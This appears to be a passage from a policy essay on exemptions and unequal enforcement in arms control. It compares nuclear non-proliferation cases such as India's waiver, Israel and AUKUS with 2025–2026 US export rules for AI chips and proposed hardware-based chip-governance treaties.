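Since 2009 Pakistan has also blocked negotiations on a treaty to stop the production of material for nuclear weapons, citing the waiver as one reason. Pakistan already feared that such a treaty would lock in India's larger stocks of this material, so the waiver probably hardened an existing policy. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that India's arsenal grew from 60 to 70 warheads in 2008 to about 180 in 2025, and Pakistan's from about 60 to about 170. Both arsenals were already growing before the waiver, and its effect on their size is unknown.

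In 2016 India applied to join the suppliers' group. China has blocked the application, arguing that members should first agree on common criteria for states outside the treaty. The consensus rule that American pressure overcame in 2008 has so far kept India out.

### Silence about Israel

Israel has never joined the non-proliferation treaty, and it neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Most outside experts believe it has had them since the late 1960s. American scientists visited its reactor at Dimona several times in that decade, but the visits ended in 1969. Declassified documents suggest that when President Richard Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir that year, they reached an understanding that the United States would stop pressing Israel to sign the treaty as long as Israel did not test or announce a weapon.

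Under such an understanding, a sponsor has a reason not to investigate suspicious evidence closely. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion. A White House panel concluded that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion. Several intelligence officials and weapons scientists disagreed, some of them suspecting an Israeli test, and the question remains unresolved. If a partner's governed chips stopped reporting for a week, its sponsor might similarly favour an explanation that required no response.

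Defenders of American silence about Israel's nuclear weapons point out that Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so has not broken it. They also argue that an open declaration would put more pressure on Israel's neighbours to build weapons of their own. The record is mixed, since Egypt ratified the treaty in 1981 but Iraq, Libya and Syria all ran secret nuclear programmes.

Arab governments and Iran call the silence a double standard, since the United States has sanctioned and bombed Iran over a programme that had not produced a weapon. In 2009 the IAEA's General Conference voted 49 to 45 to call on Israel to join the treaty, but a similar resolution failed the following year. The dispute also caused the treaty's month-long review conference in 2015 to end without an agreed document. Egypt and other Arab states had demanded a conference on banning weapons of mass destruction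 from the Middle East, and the United States, Britain and Canada rejected the plan for one.

### Submarines for Australia

AUKUS is a security partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in September 2021. Its main project is to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, whose reactors will run on weapons-grade uranium. Australia has no nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material. But under the standard inspection agreement, a state can make an arrangement with the IAEA to withdraw material from ordinary inspection while using it for a military purpose that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid, such as powering a submarine. No state had used this clause when the three governments announced their plan.

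The partners have good grounds to deny that they are bending the rules, because the clause has been in the standard agreement since the early 1970s and any member may invoke it. They plan to deliver the reactors sealed, with enough fuel for each submarine's whole life. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, and it would need a processing plant to turn the fuel into a weapon.

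In practice, few states could use the clause without a powerful ally, because very few countries build naval reactors. Before AUKUS, the United States had shared the technology only with Britain. China says the transfer would violate the purpose of the treaty. The nuclear expert James Acton argued in 2021 that the precedent posed more danger than Australia did, since a less trustworthy state could use the same clause to keep uranium away from inspectors.

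Other states were interested in naval reactors before AUKUS. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it might build them, and AUKUS has since made that plan harder to criticise. In late 2025 the United States agreed to support South Korea, another ally, in building nuclear-powered submarines.

### Tiers and caps for AI chips

In January 2025 the Biden administration applied partner exemptions to AI chips on a much larger scale. Its AI Diffusion Framework divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen US partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could import advanced chips with few restrictions. About two dozen states, including China and Russia, generally could not import them. The remaining countries, a large majority, faced limits.

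A middle-tier country was limited to about 50,000 H100-class chips through 2027, or twice that if it signed an agreement with the United States on security and export controls. Smaller orders did not count towards the limit, and companies that met security standards could obtain more. An approved company from a top-tier country could build data centres elsewhere, but it had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in the top tier and could put no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside it.

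The cap would also have worked as a safeguard. In the earlier example, a forbidden run took 290 days on 100,000 chips, so it would take about 580 days on the 50,000 allowed under the cap. A state limited to that number would have had a long breakout time, giving its rivals plenty of warning.

The middle tier included Israel, Switzerland and seventeen members of the European Union. The limits never took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Trump administration announced in May 2025, amid protests from industry and American partners and allies, that it would not enforce the framework. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed the framework only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

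### Approvals for the Gulf states

The Trump administration preferred to negotiate with individual countries. It signed an AI cooperation agreement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in May 2025. That November it allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems in return for American technology, before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

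In July 2026 the United States wrote an exemption for the UAE into its export rules by moving the country into a favoured group of mostly close allies. According to Reuters' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*, the UAE is the only member of that group outside the multilateral export control regimes, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group.

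The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the official reasons, which include the UAE's help against Iran, its role in the American and Israeli strikes of 2026, and investments in the United States worth over $1 trillion. The Commerce Department also praised the UAE's export controls and said the department kept an export control officer in the country. Some of these reasons concern the risk that chips will reach China, but many concern the UAE's friendly relations with the United States.

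The UAE's exemption is narrower than some press reports suggested. It depends on American approval of each recipient by name, as National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) points out. UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, can receive advanced chips without a licence, but their approval does not cover state-owned companies. Eight American companies, among them Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, are also approved. G42 and its affiliate Core42 are approved until 6 April 2027, and to remain so they must by then have become American companies or applied for approval. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence.

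Every final user of the chips must be on the list, but buyers and intermediaries need not be. This could allow chips to be diverted before they reach those users, although the ordinary bans on dangerous users and uses still apply.

At first, the exemption for the most powerful chips was also informal. The July amendment created a licence-free route in the regulations only for a less powerful category, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. For the top category, the Commerce Department said only in its introduction to the amendment that it would not enforce the licence requirement against approved recipients. The UAE's access to the best chips depended on that promise for some months. The November rule seems to have made the exemption formal. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes it as requiring licences for advanced chips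 going to the UAE, with an exception for approved recipients.

### Licences for a rival

China has also obtained lighter treatment, though it is not a favoured partner. After the United States restricted exports of its best AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed weaker ones for the Chinese market. The Trump administration restricted one of these, the H20, in April 2025 but reversed the decision that summer. Chinese regulators then summoned Nvidia over claims that the H20 could track its users or be switched off remotely, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Nvidia denied the claims.

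In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would deny licences for such chips, and officials now consider each application separately.

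An exporter has to show that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. The recipient must also screen its customers to keep forbidden users from renting the chips remotely.

These conditions limit China's access without requiring it to restrain its AI development. They also show that a state can obtain an exception without being an ally if its market is large enough or it can retaliate harmfully enough.

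### The rules in late 2026

The November 2026 rule that restricted Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres also changed the treatment of several American partners. The table summarises the rules for advanced American AI chips after that change took effect.

| Destination | Main rule | Lighter treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies, such as Japan and Germany | Usually no licence | Not needed, unless a data centre rents substantial computing power to Chinese or other restricted companies |
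| UAE | Licence | None needed for government agencies and approved companies |
| Saudi Arabia | Licence | Individual approvals, as for Humain |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence | None needed for American-owned companies, subject to reports |
| China | Ban on the best chips | Case-by-case licences for the H200 and weaker chips |

About forty countries already needed licences before November, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the reports for American-owned companies are monthly. The Commerce Secretary can designate more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

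A country that the United States favours in one field may not be favoured in another. Israel benefits from American silence about its nuclear weapons, but Holland & Knight notes that its chip designers cannot become "authorized" designers under the November rule. Factories need a licence to deliver these designers' advanced chips unless the United States has separately approved the designers.

American officials alone make all these decisions. For the UAE, the Commerce Secretary consults the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and should decide on an applicant within 30 days. Under the published test, officials assess American national security and foreign policy interests case by case, including the company's "compliance capabilities and track record". A company can prepare for the compliance assessment, but nobody outside Washington can predict how officials will judge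 the foreign policy interests. The government did not have to invite public comment before adopting the UAE rule.

It isn't always clear who in Washington decides, either. The Commerce Department issued the November rule, but its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of a split within the government. The Treasury Secretary also leads the AI talks with China, so the same official may have to weigh enforcement against a trade deal.

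### Whether partners lose their exemptions

Partners have sometimes lost favourable treatment after a violation, but the timing has often depended on how useful they were. Canada ended nuclear cooperation with India after India's 1974 nuclear test, and the United States later stopped supplying fuel for the Tarapur power station. In 2008, when the United States wanted India as a partner, the Nuclear Suppliers Group allowed its members to sell to India again.

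During the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan, Pakistan was the main route for American weapons to the Afghan resistance. A 1985 American law made most aid to Pakistan conditional on the president certifying each year that it did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush certified this through 1989, despite growing evidence about Pakistan's nuclear programme. In October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, Bush declined to certify and the aid stopped, but the programme had advanced in the meantime.

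No favoured government is publicly known to have lost access to AI chips after a proven breach. The nearest cases are the five countries that became subject to licensing in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified this by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", not a finding against their governments. It also threatened import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion.

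CSIS had named the UAE, Malaysia and Hong Kong as key hubs for diverted chips. Within about four months in 2026, the United States promoted the UAE and imposed licence requirements on Malaysia. The difference is smaller than it looks, because an ordinary private company now needs a licence in either country. But the UAE's government and its leading AI company are exempt, while their Malaysian counterparts are not. Better controls may justify the UAE's treatment. Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* defends the promotion by arguing that the United States had been treating a close security partner like a serious diversion risk. That made the old classification awkward, but a close security partner can also be a serious diversion risk.

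### When an exemption strengthens a regime

Exemptions can weaken a regime by giving other members a reason to demand the same or to comply less. They can also give members a place to cheat. If a treaty exempted an American partner's data centres from inspection, an American company could train a forbidden model there without altering any chip in the United States. China would have to treat the exemption as one for the United States itself, and would probably demand another for a partner of its own.

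Defenders of exemptions reply that some states will never accept the full rules, and that partial inspection is better than none. ElBaradei made this argument about India. The argument is strong if the alternative really is no inspection, but the number of inspected facilities can be misleading.

A state outside a treaty might have 400,000 uninspected AI chips, with 350,000 used by its hospitals, companies and universities and 50,000 left for secret work. Under a waiver from the treaty's members, it might put 300,000 of those chips under inspection and in return be allowed to buy 200,000 more, also under inspection. Inspectors could then see 500,000 of its 600,000 chips, or 83 per cent, where before they saw none. But the inspected chips could do all the ordinary work, leaving the other 100,000 for secret work, twice as many as before. Critics had a similar worry about India's uranium, that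 importing fuel for inspected reactors would free its domestic supply for weapons.

A better measure is how much computing power the state could devote to forbidden work before and after the exemption. In the example, the members could insist on inspecting at least 350,000 of the original chips, which would leave no more than 50,000 uninspected. They could also let the state buy new chips only as it placed old ones under inspection.

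How an exemption ends matters just as much. India's waiver left members to consult after a nuclear test, and Pakistan's aid depended on a president who had reasons to overlook the evidence. The approval for G42 and Core42 is better designed because it expires on a fixed date unless American officials act, but those officials can still renew it on their own. A treaty on governed chips could let an exemption lapse after any unexplained gap in reporting and require the consent of the sponsor's main rival to restore it. The same terms should be open to any state that accepts the same inspections. If the United States would refuse those terms to a partner of China, it is probably granting exemptions for friendship rather than restraint.

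## Who designs the chips and who would face the penalties

A state doesn't need an exemption if it designs the chips, writes the rules and judges everyone else's conduct. The United States comes closest to that position today, because American companies design most advanced AI chips. How far this would protect it from penalties depends on who holds four separate powers:

- Designing the mechanism means deciding how a chip reports or limits its use and how it resists tampering.
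- Holding the keys means controlling the secret cryptographic keys by which chips recognise a genuine licence, command or change of rules.
- Judging violations means deciding whether a state or company has broken the rules.
- Imposing penalties means making the violator bear a cost.

Different parties can hold these powers. For example, a chip's design could be public while a single government held the keys and could switch off another country's chips without a judge's approval. The table compares American export rules, a US–China agreement drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and a multilateral regime in which several states approve the chips' rules.

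| Power | American export rules | MIRI's draft | Multilateral regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the mechanism | Nvidia and other American companies | A technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes | An international body, perhaps with parts from rival blocs |
| Holding the keys | Mostly the company that designs the chip | The two governments | The approvers |
| Judging violations | US officials and courts | The two governments | Depends on the treaty |
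| Imposing penalties | The US government | The two governments, often separately | Member states or the chips themselves |

### American export rules

The Chip Security Act, a bill to make exported AI chips traceable, would leave all four powers with the United States. Asianet Newsable reports that the Commerce Department would set the tracking requirement and study further safeguards against theft and misuse.

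By November 2026 the Senate had put the act into its version of the annual defence bill, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to include the act in the final text, according to Eastland's unnamed sources. That morning, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) had quoted the head of an advocacy group who gave at least a couple of the pending chip measures up to a 65 per cent chance of passing. Scott's approval probably raised those odds.

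Chip designers also have some influence over these rules. In 2025 Nvidia led a White House-backed lobbying campaign that removed a different chip measure from the defence bill. That measure would have let American companies buy AI chips before Chinese companies could.

Nvidia has since moved towards tracking its own chips. Its Fleet Intelligence software began in late 2025 as an optional tool for managing data centres. Customers install an open-source program that sends data from their chips to an Nvidia cloud service. On newer chips, the software can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine and unaltered, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains. Nvidia issues the certificates used in these checks, so outsiders have to trust its keys.

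In November 2026 Nvidia began to require the software from Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted to become official partners. On 30 November it extended the requirement to companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI computing power, known as "neoclouds". TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also promised physical checks after delivery but disclosed no penalties for refusing. The software covered more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide.

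Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software cannot switch off a chip. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, since a customer in another country may be renting it remotely. Physical checks have weaknesses too. US prosecutors allege that one smuggling ring used replica servers to deceive inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

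The Commerce Department investigates suspected violations of export controls and can fine violators, and the Justice Department prosecutes smugglers. A bill that the Senate has passed would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their evidence, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

These penalties can fall on a chip designer if it is a company. The US government could fine Nvidia for breaking export rules, and Nvidia would have to obey the Chip Security Act's reporting duties. But the US government, as the state that designs the chips, can't be penalised under these rules because they bind only others.

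### The H20 dispute

China had already shown how a buyer might react to chips whose designer answers to a rival government. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over "backdoor security risks" in the H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a device without the owner's consent.

TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) quotes the regulator's two grounds for summoning Nvidia. American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit documents.

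A social media account with reported links to Chinese state television claimed that hardware backdoors might allow someone to shut down the H20 remotely, and it advised Chinese customers to avoid the chip, according to Điện tử Ứng dụng's *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoor. When it later introduced its monitoring software, it also denied that its chips had a remote shutdown mechanism or a built-in physical tracker.

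Neither side proved its case. The regulator's statement contained no technical evidence, and a proposal to add tracking to future chips does not show that an existing chip has a hidden function. The claim about location had some basis. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that engineers have demonstrated with Nvidia's H100 that a server can check a chip's identity and estimate its distance. But this works only if the owner lets the chip respond, which is different from a chip secretly reporting its position and very different from a foreign company being able to switch it off.

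Nvidia's denial is also hard to check. An outsider would need the company's confidential design files and would then have to confirm that the finished chips matched them.

China also had commercial reasons to be suspicious. In 2026 it blocked purchases of the H20 and the stronger H200 that Washington had approved. Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia*, citing the Financial Times, reports that China is resisting Nvidia's chips to support domestic chipmakers such as Huawei. President Trump gave a similar explanation, so the refusal is weak evidence that Chinese officials had found a backdoor.

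Distrust of its chips can still cost a designer a lot of money. Nvidia sold just over $17 billion of products in China in its 2025 financial year, mostly H20 chips. By August 2026 its sales to Chinese data centres were close to zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. American restrictions and Chinese industrial policy both contributed, and nobody knows how much of the loss came from fear of backdoors.

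A governed chip would be designed to include some of the functions that China suspected were in the H20. Its buyers would want to know who could use those functions and who could stop them.

### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would give the most important powers to the United States and China. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would set policy and adopt the budget. A technical body would design the verification methods, but either government could veto its decisions.

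The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. That is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which MIRI's researchers considered near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre before training started. Chips might also include a remote shutdown function for the council to use if it could not verify compliance.

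Suppose the United States has credible evidence that China has tampered with its chips and asks for a challenge inspection. The draft requires the council to approve such inspections by consensus, so China could block the inspection. If China agreed, it would have to grant access within 24 hours but could still reject individual inspectors. The same rules would protect the United States from an inspection that China requested.

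Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless a large majority stops it, and the accused state has no vote. MIRI's articles on the council and on inspections do not require an accused member to step aside.

Because the council would decide by consensus, the accused government could probably also block any penalty that needed the council's approval, including the remote shutdown of its chips. The technical body could order an operator to power down chips whose use it could not verify, but either government could veto that order too.

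The draft expects the two governments to police each other, which makes it less lenient than it looks. Each would verify compliance through its own intelligence agencies and receive all the information the technical body collected. If diplomacy and sanctions failed to stop a violation, governments could escalate to what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which might include disabling the violator's chips. The draft gathers chips into declared facilities partly to make them easier to disable.

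The injured government would also have one lawful response that the violator could not block, which is to have its inspectors withhold approval from every monitored training run in the violator's country. The draft does not list the grounds they would need. Withholding approval would quickly hurt companies doing permitted research, but it would not stop a secret run, and the violator could withhold its own approval in return.

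If the United States and China agreed, they could order an inspection in any other country without giving it a vote. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, would have no seat on the council, but the draft suggests it could accept inspections through a separate arrangement, much as it does for its nuclear sites.

MIRI's researchers defend this concentration of power by arguing that it reflects the two countries' lead in AI and that a small council can respond faster. The council could later admit other states, but under the consensus rule each new member would gain a veto and so become difficult to penalise.

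### Approvers and shared designs

The ruleset-based agreements that Aarne and Petrie describe could divide the powers among more states, because approvers would have to sign any change to the chips' rules. If all of them had to sign, each could block a change, which Aarne and Petrie see as protection against abuse.

Requiring unanimity also protects an approver that has cheated. Suppose there are five approvers, and each has a 90 per cent chance of signing a justified penalty. If they decided independently, all five would sign in about 59 per cent of cases. If one of them were the violator and always refused, a unanimous penalty would be impossible, but a rule requiring only four signatures would still allow a penalty in about 66 per cent of cases.

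Aarne and Petrie consider such supermajorities as an alternative to unanimous approval. They also propose that each update to the rules expire after a limited time, with a baseline set of rules as a fallback. Expiry could solve part of the enforcement problem. If the rules that let a state use its chips at full capacity had to be renewed every few months, the other approvers could penalise a violator by refusing to sign. The accused state could not veto their refusal, just as Russia could not veto the return of sanctions on Iran.

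This would work only if each state's chips had their own rules. If one set of rules covered every chip, the lapse would also punish states that had done nothing wrong. The change would not affect chips on which the violator had already disabled the mechanism.

Smaller states could share one approver's key and vote on how to use it. If forty states shared a key and required a two-thirds majority, 27 of them would have to agree before the key could be used. They could block new restrictions aimed at their chips, but they could not impose a penalty on a great power unless enough other approvers joined them.

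The approvers' keys would not protect anyone if the chip's design contained a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security features would be good enough, because companies hurry to release their chips and buyers can rarely judge their security. They suggest that governments pay for open-source designs, which experts from every country could examine, or develop a new design together and make each engineer justify every choice.

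An open design is easier to trust than a secret one, but people may still suspect that it contains a planted weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention two American encryption standards that people suspected the National Security Agency (NSA) of weakening. One was DES, from the 1970s, and the suspicion was partly mistaken. Researchers learned years later that changes to its internal tables had strengthened it against an attack then unknown to the public, although the NSA had also favoured a shorter key that made the cipher easier to break by trial and error.

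The other standard, Dual_EC_DRBG, generated random numbers for encryption. Its specification was public, yet in 2007 two cryptographers showed that whoever had chosen its constants could have kept a secret key to predict its output. Nobody could tell from the constants alone whether such a key existed. Rival engineers might have prevented the problem by demanding a reason for each constant.

States that could not cooperate this closely might use duplicate security processors, one from each of two rival blocs. A chip would work only if both processors gave the same answer, so a backdoor in one would not be enough to defeat the chip's security. Aarne and Petrie give an example in which this raises the cost of security from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost. Countries outside both blocs could trust the chips as long as they did not expect the blocs to collude. But either bloc might be able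 to shut down chips everywhere by making its own processor give wrong answers.

Physical protection is harder to check than software or a processor's logic, because engineers have no comparable way to prove that an enclosure will resist attack. Aarne and Petrie therefore think the protection may need a new, jointly developed design. An inspector would still have to confirm that the factory had built the approved design.

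### Whether designers would escape

A state that designed the mechanism might know weaknesses that inspectors did not. In the earlier deterrence example, a loss of about 5.1 was enough to deter a violator that kept part of its gain, but only if inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of detecting the violation. If inside knowledge reduced that chance to 30 per cent, the loss would have to exceed 27. A penalty large enough to deter an ordinary member might therefore not deter a designer.

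A designer with access to factories might also make ungoverned chips, though no state controls the whole of advanced production alone.

Control of the evidence could be just as useful to an accused state. To decide whether someone has altered a chip, inspectors may need the original design files, an untouched chip for comparison and the certificates that establish the suspect chip's identity. If the state's own company supplied all of these, inspectors would be relying mainly on that company's evidence.

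A seller's own count of its chips is not independent evidence, even though it may be correct. For example, Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is under investigation for suspected chip diversion and denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had "counted every one" of the chips it had deployed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, but American and Singaporean authorities kept investigating.

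A country that designs chips and also runs many data centres would face more inspections than most states. Suppose inspectors choose 1,000 of the world's chips at random. One country has 60 per cent of the world's chips, another has 5 per cent, and each has altered one chip in 500. About 600 chips in the sample would come from the first country, giving inspectors a 70 per cent chance of picking at least one altered chip there. In the second country, the chance would be under 10 per cent.

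The United States would probably be the larger country in such a comparison, so a treaty with equal inspections would expose it more than almost any other country. That exposure would not help inspectors if they could not recognise the alteration, or if American law kept them out of the most sensitive sites. MIRI's draft would allow less physical access to facilities that mattered for national security.

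Designers would also lose out even if they followed every rule. MIRI's draft would restrict research into faster or more efficient AI chips, track new chips from the factory onwards and let the council limit annual production. Countries that only buy chips would have much less to give up.

The claim that designers would rarely face penalties is strongest for American export rules, which cannot penalise the US government. Under MIRI's draft, the claim holds for penalties from the council, but the United States and China could still act against each other on their own. If a penalty needs approvers' signatures, whether a designer state would face one depends mostly on whether its own signature counts when it is the accused.

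A multilateral treaty could exclude that signature and reduce the designer's control over the evidence. Before selling a new chip, its designer could deposit the design files and sealed examples from each production run with laboratories in several countries. Inspectors could then compare a suspect chip with one that the accused state had been unable to access since delivery. Companies would object to sharing their designs, and the laboratories would have to protect the deposits from theft. Without a similar arrangement, inspectors would need the designer's help to investigate it.

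## Whether other states would accept unequal enforcement

Even if the United States and China designed the chips and policed each other, they would need other countries to admit inspectors, report smuggled chips and join in penalties. A sceptic could argue that these countries would refuse:

- States join only agreements they regard as fair.
- An agreement is unfair if it punishes weak violators and spares strong ones.
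- Most states would therefore stay out of a chip treaty that a great power could break without consequences.

The second premise is plausible, but the first is too strong. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty favours five states over its other members, yet it has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only a partial test of whether states would accept unequal enforcement, because it openly gives five states lighter rules. A chip treaty might set the same rules for everyone but go unenforced against its strongest members. Other governments might find that harder to tolerate than a privilege they knew about before signing.

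### Why states joined a treaty they disliked

Many governments resented the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty from the start. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified American documents, shows that Italians complained of "second-class status" and Brazilians of an affront to their sovereignty. Australia's prime minister did not want to commit to 25 years without the option of building a bomb.

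But a state without nuclear weapons could still want an unequal treaty if the alternative was more neighbours with bombs. In 1959, Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons, took the lead at the UN in proposing an agreement against their spread.

Fear of neighbours could also keep states out. Pakistan would not sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without India, and Argentina and Chile would not sign without Brazil. The three South American countries joined in the 1990s, although the treaty was no fairer than before. By then Argentina and Brazil had civilian governments and had begun inspecting each other's nuclear sites on equal terms.

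Security guarantees persuaded some governments to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany, Japan and Australia already had American protection. Goldschmidt's *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* adds that in 1968 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union promised to help any non-nuclear member that faced a nuclear attack or threat. India had no comparable ally and looked for stronger guarantees without success.

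A chip treaty could not easily offer the same reassurance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a promise by leading states not to develop technology that would undermine others' nuclear deterrents. Such a promise would help only countries with nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector, and Aarne and Petrie expect it to be extremely hard to verify.

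The nuclear treaty also offered technology. Article IV confirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to help one another develop it. West Germany, Japan and Italy feared losing business to the nuclear powers, so they insisted on complete freedom in civilian nuclear work. West Germany signed an agreement with Britain and the Netherlands to enrich uranium in March 1970, the same week the treaty took effect.

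In Article VI all members, including the nuclear powers, promised to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline.

Other states had less choice about accepting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet Union was willing to open its allies' facilities to inspectors if West Germany had to do the same. Goldschmidt writes of the allies that this "seems not to have pleased them very much". South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 under pressure from the United States and Canada, on which it relied for reactors. So near-universal membership doesn't mean that the members thought the bargain was fair.

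### Johnson's offer to open American reactors

West Germany and Japan objected that inspections would burden only countries without nuclear weapons. They worried that inspectors might steal trade secrets from German and Japanese companies while American competitors went uninspected.

On 2 December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect all nuclear activities in the United States "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Johnson said the United States was not asking other countries to accept inspections that it would refuse itself, as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013). The offer covered more than 80 reactors, according to a 4 December newspaper report archived on Papers Past. Britain made a similar offer, but the Soviet Union refused to make one.

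In principle this answered the complaint about espionage, because American companies would run the same risk, but West Germany had other reasons to oppose the treaty. A declassified American analysis in the Wilson Center Digital Archive describes a fear that the Soviet Union would hinder West German research by claiming that it served a secret weapons programme. The analysts thought political and military concerns mattered more than any of these specific objections.

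The United States also wrote West German suggestions into the draft treaty, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *The President's Trip to Germany (Chancellor Adenauer's Funeral), April 1967* (1967). Johnson joked that "the Germans had practically written the Treaty as it stands now". Even so, West Germany did not sign until November 1969, under a new government, and did not ratify until 1975. Japan ratified in 1976. Johnson's offer probably helped, but it was one of several concessions.

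### How little the offer changed

All five nuclear powers eventually signed voluntary inspection agreements with the IAEA, but the agency has made little use of them. Hiroshima Prefecture (2026) lists ten facilities in the five countries that were under IAEA safeguards, or held safeguarded material, in 2024: three in France, three in Britain, two in China, one in Russia, and a storage site in the United States. The IAEA could therefore vouch only for nuclear material in "selected facilities".

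In 1980 Goldschmidt, who then chaired the IAEA's Board of Governors, had expected something like this. He compared the nuclear powers to a traveller who may choose which suitcases the customs officers open. He also doubted that the agency would spend much on inspections with no practical value.

Money was the main obstacle, according to Arms Control Wonk. Inspecting one more civilian reactor in the United States proves very little, because the country can legally make weapons elsewhere. In 1996 an American laboratory estimated that inspecting all the nuclear material in the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 person-days a year, compared with 8,200 for the IAEA's existing work.

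Inspections in the United States and China would be much more valuable under a chip treaty that limited the great powers too. They would serve the treaty's main purpose, which would be to check those two countries, and would no longer be just a gesture to other members.

### India's refusal and the promise of disarmament

India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Singh (1998), then an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He asked why nuclear weapons would be dangerous in India's hands if they made the five recognised powers safer. He also objected that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had extended it indefinitely in 1995, which in his view made the inequality permanent.

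Singh objected to unequal enforcement as well as unequal rules. He accused China of violating the treaty by helping Pakistan's nuclear programme, and wrote that "nuclear powers that assist or condone proliferation are subject to no penalty". This resembles the sceptic's argument about chips, since a government cited a great power's impunity to justify staying outside a regime.

India probably had stronger reasons than China's impunity for staying out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had already refused to sign in 1968, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi wanted to keep the nuclear option because of China and Pakistan. Punishing China for helping Pakistan would still have left China with nuclear weapons. India also obtained much of the benefit of membership without joining, through the 2008 waiver.

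Countries that did join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have grown impatient with the five nuclear powers it recognises. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but the five are modernising their weapons and China is building more. The treaty's review conference in May 2026 ended without an agreed document, as the previous two had.

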